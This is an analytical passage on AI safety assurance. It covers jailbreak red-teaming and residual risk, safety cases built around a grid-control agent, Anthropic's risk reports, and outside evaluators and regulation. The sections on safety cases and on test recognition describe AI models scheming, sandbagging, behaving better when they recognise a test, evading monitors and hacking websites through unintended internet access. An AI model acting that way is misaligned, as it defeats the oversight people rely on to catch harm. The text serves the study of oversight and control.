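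Anthropic's 2025 paper "Constitutional Classifiers" is one of the more detailed accounts by a developer of testing a safeguard. In an automated test, the classifiers cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. They increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used about 24% more computing. In a bug bounty for an earlier version, people spent an estimated 3,000 hours without finding a "universal jailbreak", a general method that works across many harmful requests, but participants in a public challenge in February 2025 found one.

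AISI measures how long its red-teamers need to find such a method. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, says that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. In a public competition that Ziosi and colleagues describe, participants recorded over 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI.

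These results show that safeguards can make misuse much slower, which is useful, but they don't show that a determined attacker will fail.

Testers also have to measure false refusals, because a model that refuses everything would pass every test of harmful requests. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes how several models responded when a researcher asked about a laboratory method for preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while the open-weight models gave useful answers. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that false refusals may push researchers to models with weaker safeguards, where the original developer can no longer monitor misuse.

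### From test results to residual risk

To estimate residual risk, a developer has to combine its test results with an estimate of who will attack and how hard they will try. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers and outside researchers have begun to do this, using expert estimates of attackers' skill, resources and patience.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year want a model's help to black out a region. All the figures in this table are invented.

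| Attackers | Number a year | Give up after | Chance that each succeeds with the model's help | Expected outages a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 900 | 1 hour | 1 in 100,000 | 0.009 |
| Persistent | 90 | 2 days | 1 in 10,000 | 0.009 |
| Determined | 10 | Several months | 1 in 1,000 | 0.010 |

If the safeguards take ten minutes to defeat, all the attackers get help and the expected total is 0.028 outages a year. If the developer makes the safeguards 40 times slower to defeat, they take nearly seven hours, and the casual attackers, who make up 90% of all attackers, give up. Expected outages fall by only about a third, to 0.019 a year, because the remaining attackers are the most dangerous.

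The developer should then vary its assumptions to see which ones matter. If there are 30 determined attackers instead of 10, the residual risk is 0.039, which is higher than the original estimate without the improvement. Knowing how many determined attackers there are would therefore be more useful than timing the red team more precisely. But the developer may never get a good count, whereas it can hire a red team next week.

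### Why the results go out of date

Nuclear engineers can estimate how often a pump fails to start from thousands of starts at many plants. The rate may change as the pump ages, but pumps neither look for ways to fail nor learn from other pumps' failures. Aircraft makers also have long service records for common parts such as valves and generators. Engineers can use these failure rates for years if the parts and their working conditions stay much the same.

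A jailbreak rate is not stable in this way because attackers can share what works. If one determined person in the example above published a method, the casual attackers could succeed again, and the expected number of outages would quickly return to 0.028. The developer's earlier test would then no longer describe the risk, even though it accurately recorded what the red team found.

New tools can have the same effect. In February 2026, two months after the British government announced the 40-fold improvement, AISI introduced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours that human red-teamers had needed were then no longer a safe guide to the effort an attacker would need.

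Safeguards also change when nobody is attacking them. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes repeated tests of released models on 542 biology questions, ranging from harmless to extremely dangerous. In early November, the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered jumped from about 37% to 57%. The change helped biologists, but it made October's test results out of date.

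A developer should therefore record the date, the exact version and the attackers' resources with each result, and repeat the test after any change to the model or its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends tracking how attacks develop after release. A jailbreak rate, unlike a pump's failure rate, needs an expiry date even if the developer changes nothing, because new attacks can make it outdated.

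The grid company needs to treat unintentional errors and deliberate attacks differently. For errors, it can measure the interlock's miss rate over years, much as a nuclear plant measures a pump's failure rate, as long as it restarts the measurement whenever the developer replaces the model. It can't rely on that rate against an intruder who has studied the interlock's rules.

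## Writing a safety case for an AI system

The grid company now has a list of hazards, an estimate of the risk, a limit and some test results. To decide whether to keep using the agent, it needs an argument that connects them. A safety case puts that argument in writing, so an engineer who disagrees with the conclusion can find the step they think is wrong.

### The parts and the two notations

A safety case has five parts:

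- **Claim:** a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent cannot switch the main lines".
- **Context:** what the claim covers, including the version of the system, the place and the use.
- **Argument:** the reasoning from the evidence to the claim, usually by way of smaller claims.
- **Evidence:** test results, simulations, calculations and records.
- **Assumptions:** statements that the argument needs but does not establish.

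Safety cases can be long, so engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly developed at the University of York in the 1990s, a claim is called a "goal" and appears in a rectangle. A "strategy" in a parallelogram explains how the author divides a goal into smaller ones, and a "solution" in a circle identifies the evidence at the bottom. Context and assumptions have their own symbols at the side. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN.

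Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), a notation from the British consultancy Adelard, has only three main symbols. The safety case writer puts an "argument" between each claim and the evidence below it to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Context and assumptions usually go into the wording rather than into separate symbols.

In GSN, a solution is only a reference to data. "Simulation report 14" is a solution, but "the simulation shows that local orders are safe" is a claim that the author has to argue for.

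### A safety case for the grid agent

As long as the agent can switch the main lines, the company expects 0.03 fatal wide outages a year, 300 times its limit of 0.0001. The interlock and the operator do not keep the risk within the limit, and an honest safety case would include that fact.

Suppose the company now restricts the agent to local circuits. It can then make this case:

The main claim is that the agent will cause fewer than 0.0001 fatal wide outages a year. The current version of the agent proposes orders for local breakers in one region, and engineers write all orders for the main lines. The assumption is that the company's list of local breakers is correct. The agent could cause a wide outage only by switching a main line, or by switching local lines in a way that brings down the rest. Sub-claims 1 and 2 rule out these two routes, and sub-claim 3 covers later changes.

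| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent cannot submit an order for a main-line breaker. | A review of its permissions and network connections; failed attempts by testers to submit such orders |
| 2. No order for local breakers can cause a wide outage. | Simulations of local switching at peak load and with any one main line out of service |
| 3. If sub-claim 1 or 2 stops being true, the company will suspend the agent in time. | A daily automatic test of the permissions; a rule that engineers repeat the simulations after any change to the network; a named manager with the authority to suspend the agent |

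An objection about maintenance work would defeat this case. Crews sometimes connect two local circuits so that power can flow through them from one main substation to another. If the agent opened a breaker on that temporary link, the main lines could overload. The simulations covered only the network's normal arrangement, so they provide no evidence about this one. Sub-claim 2 is therefore false, and the main claim is unsupported until the company either keeps the agent off linked circuits or simulates them too.

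The claim is also narrow. A local outage could still kill a patient on a ventilator, and an order could leave a line live while a crew works on it, so the company needs separate claims for those dangers. The case does not cover the orders that engineers now write by hand, even though these may be more dangerous than the agent's were.

### Three kinds of argument for AI models

Two papers from 2024 set out how AI developers might write safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, describes what a case should contain and how companies and governments could use it. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, by Clymer and colleagues, sorts arguments that a system will not cause a catastrophe into four kinds. The system may be unable to cause one, safeguards may prevent it from doing so, or developers may have grounds to trust it. The fourth kind,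 for much more powerful systems, is that AI advisers who have earned people's trust vouch for the system's safety.

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) then used this work to develop templates. The best known, *Safety case template for frontier AI: A cyber inability argument* (Goemans and colleagues, 2024), came from a collaboration with GovAI. The developer first describes how a model could help a cyberattacker. It then chooses test tasks that represent the hard steps, gives the model good tools and prompts, and records how well it performs. The developer argues that if the model fails tasks that are easier than the real attack, it could not help much with that attack.

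An inability argument is the simplest kind because it needs no safeguards, but it stops working as models improve. OpenAI can no longer use one for Astra's cyber capabilities because it has confirmed that they are Critical. Anthropic expects the same to happen with misalignment. According to its policy, a developer's first argument that its models will not commit sabotage may "rely heavily on capability limitations", but later ones will probably need evidence about monitoring, restrictions and the models' tendencies.

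*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which AISI staff helped to write, takes the second approach. A hypothetical developer asks a red team to measure how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. The developer then uses that measurement in a model of how many would-be attackers would give up, much like the earlier example with casual, persistent and determined attackers. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so a new jailbreak changes the safety case's result as well as the test score.

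Safeguards may also have to stop the AI model itself. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025) concerns an AI agent that works inside an AI company and might leak sensitive data. A red team builds a version of the agent that tries to leak data in a copy of its working environment. The developer must then argue that the red team brought out the model's full capabilities, that the safeguards will work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the real risk is conservative. The grid company's case is also a control argument, because the model can write a dangerous main-line order and the case relies on permissions to stop it.

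A developer makes a trust argument when a model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) relies on a training method in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides which is right. The developer would have to show that this training makes a model honest, and that the model stays honest once people use it. Those claims are much harder to support than a claim about permissions, because nobody can observe honesty directly.

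### What Google and Anthropic produce

Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical capability level. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fuller public examples of Google's reasoning. In it, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed tests of whether a model can get round oversight and whether it understands its own situation. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). This is an inability argument, so it too will fail once models pass the tests.

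Anthropic publishes its arguments at greater length. Its earlier policy required an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for automated research. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), written as practice for this requirement, assessed the company's models as of summer 2025. It found a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that their misaligned actions would contribute to a later catastrophe. The current policy replaced the affirmative case with regular Risk Reports.

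Anthropic's Risk Report resembles a safety case, with claims, evidence and a conclusion, but it covers all the company's models and activities instead of one system in one setting. For each threat model, it describes the danger, the relevant models, what they can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk. It estimates both the risk Anthropic's own systems add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. The report ends by judging whether the benefits of the company's work outweigh the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that they did, because the work kept it in a position to do beneficial things. Anthropic has not set a limit against which readers could check this result, though they can check the reasoning.

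The February report gave four ratings:

| Threat model | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The argument about sabotage rested on four claims about Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. Experience with similar models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Anthropic's assessment found none. The model was not capable enough to have undermined that assessment. It also had limited ability to carry out long tasks or to reason without leaving a readable trace.

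In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low, but higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to low, citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that AI was significantly speeding up Anthropic's research, though the company did not think it had doubled the speed.

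The August report runs to 186 pages, and its argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear across many situations, and unknown kinds that would appear only in particular ones. For each, it uses the same formula:

expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

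This has the form of a nuclear risk assessment, but Anthropic mostly uses words such as "low" and "somewhat likely" instead of numbers, so the estimates cannot be multiplied together.

Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail without the first, which is that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the models had such capabilities, a clean record would be weak evidence that they are safe. Mowshowitz thinks the first claim is probably true for now but points out that the evidence comes from tests, in which a model with covert capabilities might hide them.

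Another claim is that Anthropic would catch a misaligned model in time. The argument is that a model would need many attempts to do serious harm, some of them would happen where Anthropic was monitoring, and the monitors would notice at least one. If monitors caught 1 in 20 attempts and their misses were independent, they would have a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 attempts. The misses would not be independent if the monitors could not recognise a certain kind of misbehaviour, because they would then miss every attempt of that kind.

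Mowshowitz notes that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only during a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

The same report contains an example of a control that was not running where it should have been. Anthropic relies on classifiers to block help with biological weapons, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The February report had listed real-time classifiers among the main protections for Anthropic's most capable models. The red-team results behind that statement may have been accurate, but they did not apply to conversations the classifiers never checked. A safety case needs evidence that each control works and that it is switched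 on everywhere the argument relies on it.

### The criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI developers for arguing for safety only when a model is nearly ready. This matters because an engineer who keeps a hazard log from the start can show which dangers the design removed, which ones remain, and who is dealing with each or has accepted it. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers are well placed to keep such logs because they already publish test results and reports on the risks of each new model. Developers would still have to connect each hazard to an action and a responsible person.

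To keep a log, developers would also have to decide what counts as a hazard. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Engineers already regard a badly specified goal as a hazard, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether it becomes one only when the expected damage reaches that level. The grid company would want to log a dangerous order even if the interlock blocked it.

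Their other main criticism is that the cyber template rests the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The grid company made the same mistake when it put its simulations directly under sub-claim 2. If it had written out the missing step, "the simulations cover every arrangement of the network in which the agent will work", someone who knew about the temporary links would probably have objected.

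Feakins and colleagues drew a GSN diagram of the kind of safety case they want. The top goal is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two hazardous events appear below it, help with weapons and deceptive alignment, each with controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The supporting evidence comes from published research on various models, so a developer would still have to find out whether it could fill in the diagram for its own model.

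AI developers have a partial answer to the complaint about timing. Anthropic's policy requires each Risk Report to cover changes in safeguards since the last one, and the August report discloses problems that occurred during development. Mowshowitz lists several, including training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and letting unmonitored agents use sensitive resources. Anthropic also exposed models' written reasoning to grading during training, which can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. Safety engineers ask for this sort of evidence from development. Including it makes the report more useful, though less persuasive, because much of it weakens Anthropic's case.

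### Arguing towards a conclusion

Nancy Leveson, who developed the theory behind STPA, raised a more basic objection to safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe are prone to confirmation bias, so they tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in a hazard analysis.

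The Nimrod inquiry found that the people who worked on the aircraft's safety case widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They therefore had little reason to suspect that a leaking fuel pipe and a hot duct, which had been close together for decades, could destroy the aircraft.

In a smaller example, most of the automated tests of research ability in Anthropic's February report had become too easy to be informative, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with the survey. Its introduction stated that Anthropic would use the results to rule the capability in or out, and one question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic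 then contacted only the five people whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they meant. Four then agreed that the model fell short, and one never directly answered the question.

The lowest answer staff could choose, "unlikely", was also too broad, because it covered any chance below 50% within three months. A grid operator could truthfully give that answer about an agent that causes 0.3 wide outages a year, which has a 7% chance of causing one in three months, and about an agent five times as dangerous, which has a 31% chance. METR judged the evidence in the report inadequate. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of outside evidence, including its own tests and several months of public use.

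In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research argues that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. He thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to gather evidence about risk throughout development, so his criticism applies to the way AI researchers have used the method. Both could be right. The Nimrod's safety case had the fault that Greenblatt describes, and it came from the industry that Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to learn from.

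Anthropic has adopted something close to Greenblatt's format, promising in its policy to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk as well as the case for safety. The survey shows that a new format does not remove the bias. A more direct remedy is to have a separate team try to defeat the argument, and to publish any objections that remain unanswered.

Touzet and colleagues at SaferAI add that a safety case does not replace a risk model. The grid company had to estimate the rate of fatal outages to learn that its first claim failed by a factor of 300. Without that estimate, a good writer could have made a convincing case for letting the agent switch the main lines by citing the interlock, the trained operator and several years without an outage.

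### Stating how confident the author is

A safety case usually concludes that a system is acceptably safe, but a reader also needs to know how likely that conclusion is to be wrong. For the grid company, that likelihood matters more than the measured miss rates, because the agent causes no wide outages if all three sub-claims are true. The remaining risk comes from the chance that at least one of them is false.

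Suppose the company is 95% confident in each sub-claim and the doubts are independent. Its confidence that all three are true is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 86%

If a false sub-claim would make the agent as dangerous as before, the expected number of fatal outages is:

0.14 × 0.03 ≈ 0.004 a year

That is about 40 times the limit. To meet the limit, the company could accept at most a 1 in 300 chance that the case is wrong, and a few simulations can't justify that much confidence. If it also added the second interlock it considered earlier, fatal outages would stay at about 0.0035 a year even if a sub-claim were false, and the company could accept a 1 in 35 chance that the case is wrong. A control can therefore be worth adding even if it seems unnecessary when the argument is right.

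Safety engineers have several ways to record doubt. In GSN, an author can mark a point in the diagram and attach a separate argument about how confident to be in that point. Other methods start from "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false, such as the temporary link between local circuits. The author lists the defeaters and either answers each one or marks it as unresolved.

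*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applied one such method to an argument that a model could not help much with cyberattacks. The researchers found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but the attempt improved the safety case. They also proposed a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway reviewed methods that calculate confidence in a whole argument from its parts. They showed that the methods could give implausible results and advised engineers to validate them before relying on them. The grid calculation has the same weakness because the company would have to guess the 95%, so it is mainly useful for showing how little doubt the limit allows.

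In August, Anthropic's claims implied that the risk from the eight pathways it had considered was very low, but it added a margin and rated the risk as low because it had become less certain of those claims. This is a reasonable precaution, although a reader can't tell whether one step on a verbal scale is a large enough margin.

### When a model recognises the test

Most evidence about a model's tendencies comes from watching it in invented situations. A model that realises it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of test cases.

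A hypothetical example shows how much a model's ability to recognise tests could matter. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a dangerous tendency, which would appear in 1 out of 20 tests that the model doesn't recognise. The developer runs 100 tests and sees no sign of the tendency. If the model never recognises a test, the developer can lower its estimate to less than 0.1%. If a dangerous model would recognise 96% of the tests and behave well in those, only about four tests could reveal the tendency, and the estimate falls to about 8%.

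This is close to the worst case, because a model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it otherwise would. But recognising a test does sometimes change behaviour. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests for deception, in which a training method reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Schoen and colleagues (2025), who did that work, also found that models were less likely to act covertly when they were aware of being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when the models think the situation is real.

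In the August report, Anthropic argues that test recognition only partly undermines its assessments. Mowshowitz replies that test recognition would undermine them most if the model were dangerous, which is the possibility they are meant to exclude. Mowshowitz sees value in properly monitored pilot use inside the company, because the model is then doing real work. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test.

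According to Anthropic's policy, the problem will get worse. The policy recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, developers consider whether those systems have manipulated key evidence. A trust argument would be weakened most, because it relies on how the model chooses to behave. An inability argument is also vulnerable, since a model could fail a test on purpose. The grid company's argument is less vulnerable because the permissions, if they work, will block an order for a main line whether or not the agent treats the situation as a test.

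## Independent checks and revision after release

The grid company wrote its own safety case, so the people who judged the agent safe enough also wanted to use it. In nuclear power and aviation, a government regulator reviews the argument and can refuse permission. Frontier AI developers have begun to let outsiders check their work, but in Europe and the United States nobody outside the company has to approve a model before release.

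### Regulators that can say no

A British nuclear operator needs a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation, which can delay a new stage of work until it is satisfied and can order the operator to shut down a process. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two inspectors at each working power plant. Industry fees pay most of the commission's costs, but a plant's owner can't choose the inspectors or edit their reports.

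An aircraft maker needs a type certificate, the regulator's finding that a design meets the safety rules, before airlines can fly a new model. The regulator can also ground a model after certifying it, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did for 20 months from March 2019, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had killed 346 people.

The FAA had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before it crashed. The FAA delegates much of its checking to manufacturers' own engineers, and it had relied heavily on Boeing's staff. How well a regulator can use its power to refuse permission therefore depends on how well it knows the design.

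### What outside assessors of AI can do

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three jobs for an outside assessor:

- **Confirmation.** The assessor checks the developer's own work, by repeating its tests, reviewing its methods or following its reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion.
- **Robustness.** The assessor tests the model with methods of its own, or attacks the safeguards.
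- **Supplementation.** The assessor lends the developer expertise it lacks, such as knowledge of pathogens.

For the grid agent, an engineer from another company could repeat the simulations of local switching and get the same results. That would confirm the results but wouldn't reveal the temporary links between circuits that the simulations left out. An engineer who designed new tests would have a better chance of finding those links.

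Limited access restricts what assessors can do in all three jobs. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need, to protect training data and model weights. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work and that no technical standards exist for it, which makes results from different assessors hard to compare.

Outside assessors have usually seen a model only late in its development. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions before release, but Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider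 can't see by testing the model. The industry has responded with embedded evaluators, who work inside the company for weeks or months.

### Outside review at Anthropic

Under Anthropic's policy, an outside organisation must review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version leaves out too much for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the reviewer.

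The reviewer gets an almost complete copy within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions are reasonable. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still decide what to do. They may decide before the review is finished, though Anthropic hopes to change this so that the review comes first.

Anthropic judges whether a model has crossed the threshold, so it largely controls whether the review is compulsory. In practice, it has done more than the policy requires. After METR reviewed part of the February 2026 report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version in line with the changes they had discussed.

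In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The stated aim is to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of the company's systems and the company's own, which is much more ambitious than the Forum's minimum. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto METR's conclusions.

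The first results came on 5 November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

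The same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of that August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public wording was defensible, but only readers of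 the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November) named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first four.

Their access is narrower than the promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an OpenAI employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can use a few models, read the models' unedited reasoning and study selected tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides whether to grant more access, and Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refuses.

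Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst dangers arise before release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will still get the full findings.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer assignment, in which six people will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment, their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. They will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and can publicly explain the limits of their work.

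Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which might well deter an employee with a safety complaint from getting in touch. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access over time.

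In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

### Government institutes and the White House accord

The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test some models before release. They have government expertise, including in classified subjects such as nuclear weapons, but depend on developers for access to the models. They advise developers but cannot license models.

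In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

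The table compares who can check what.

| Checker | What it sees | Independence | What the company can keep out of public reports | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or aviation regulator | Whatever it needs for the licence or certificate | Government staff, though the FAA delegates work to manufacturers' engineers | Trade secrets and security details | Yes |
| Reviewer under Anthropic's policy | A nearly complete Risk Report | No financial interest or close personal ties | Confidential information | No |
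| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and data, much as an employee would | Nonprofit, with some social ties to AI companies' staff | Non-public information, but METR can say so | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models and selected tests | Unpaid; OpenAI approves the staff | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | Has worked with OpenAI before | Confidential information, but Apollo can explain the limits | No |
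| UK AI Security Institute | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Government staff | Depends on the agreement | No |

### Whether these checks are independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

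Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a family or romantic relationship with anyone at the company or share a home with them. It doesn't mention friendships or past relationships. The field is so small that a stricter rule might exclude most of the people who know how to do the work.

METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are evidence that it can be candid, but not that it has authority over the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some banks have on site. But bank supervisors work for a government that can impose penalties, and a bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes what they find.

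Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that an auditor needs a claim it can verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence so that researchers can develop standards, instead of asking the public to trust an evaluator's private judgement. Because of Anthropic's redactions in November, for example, six METR employees could weigh the evidence and everyone else had to rely on them.

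Some evidence would help competitors or attackers, so not everything can be published. Nuclear inspectors also read secret documents, but they compare them with published principles. METR has no equivalent set of published principles, which makes its conclusions harder for outsiders to check.

So far, developers themselves have decided when to stop. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that safety and security could keep up. Nobody outside the company had the power to order the pause, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessment, testing, audits and embedded evaluators.

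### What the law requires

**European Union.** A company that signs the Code of Practice must give the AI Office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. It must normally have qualified outside evaluators test the model too, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. The power to restrict or withdraw a model is the closest thing to a nuclear inspector's power to shut a plant, but it applies after release. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

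California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. Before releasing a model, they must also disclose to what extent they used outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

**New York.** The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

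**Illinois.** Large developers will need an independent audit every year from 2028. It will be the first American state to require one.

There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. The AI Office has had its powers for four months, and the New York law isn't yet in force. One difficulty is that a law enforcing a company's own promises gives the company a reason to word them loosely. In an early dispute in California, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI in February 2026 of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case.

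### How quickly developers must report incidents

The deadlines for AI developers are mostly longer than those in aviation and nuclear power.

| Rules | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear | A plant declares an emergency | 1 hour |
| US aviation | A manufacturer finds that a defect caused a listed failure, such as certain fires | 24 hours |
| California | An incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
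| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | A safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

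Suppose the grid agent causes a six-hour outage and a patient dies. The disruption is serious but reversible, so the model's developer would probably have ten days to report it under the Code. The developer can meet that deadline only if the grid company tells it what happened. In California the developer might not have to report the incident, because the law's definition of a critical incident centres on catastrophic risk, stolen weights, loss of control and deception by the model, not ordinary mistakes.

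### Grading the frameworks

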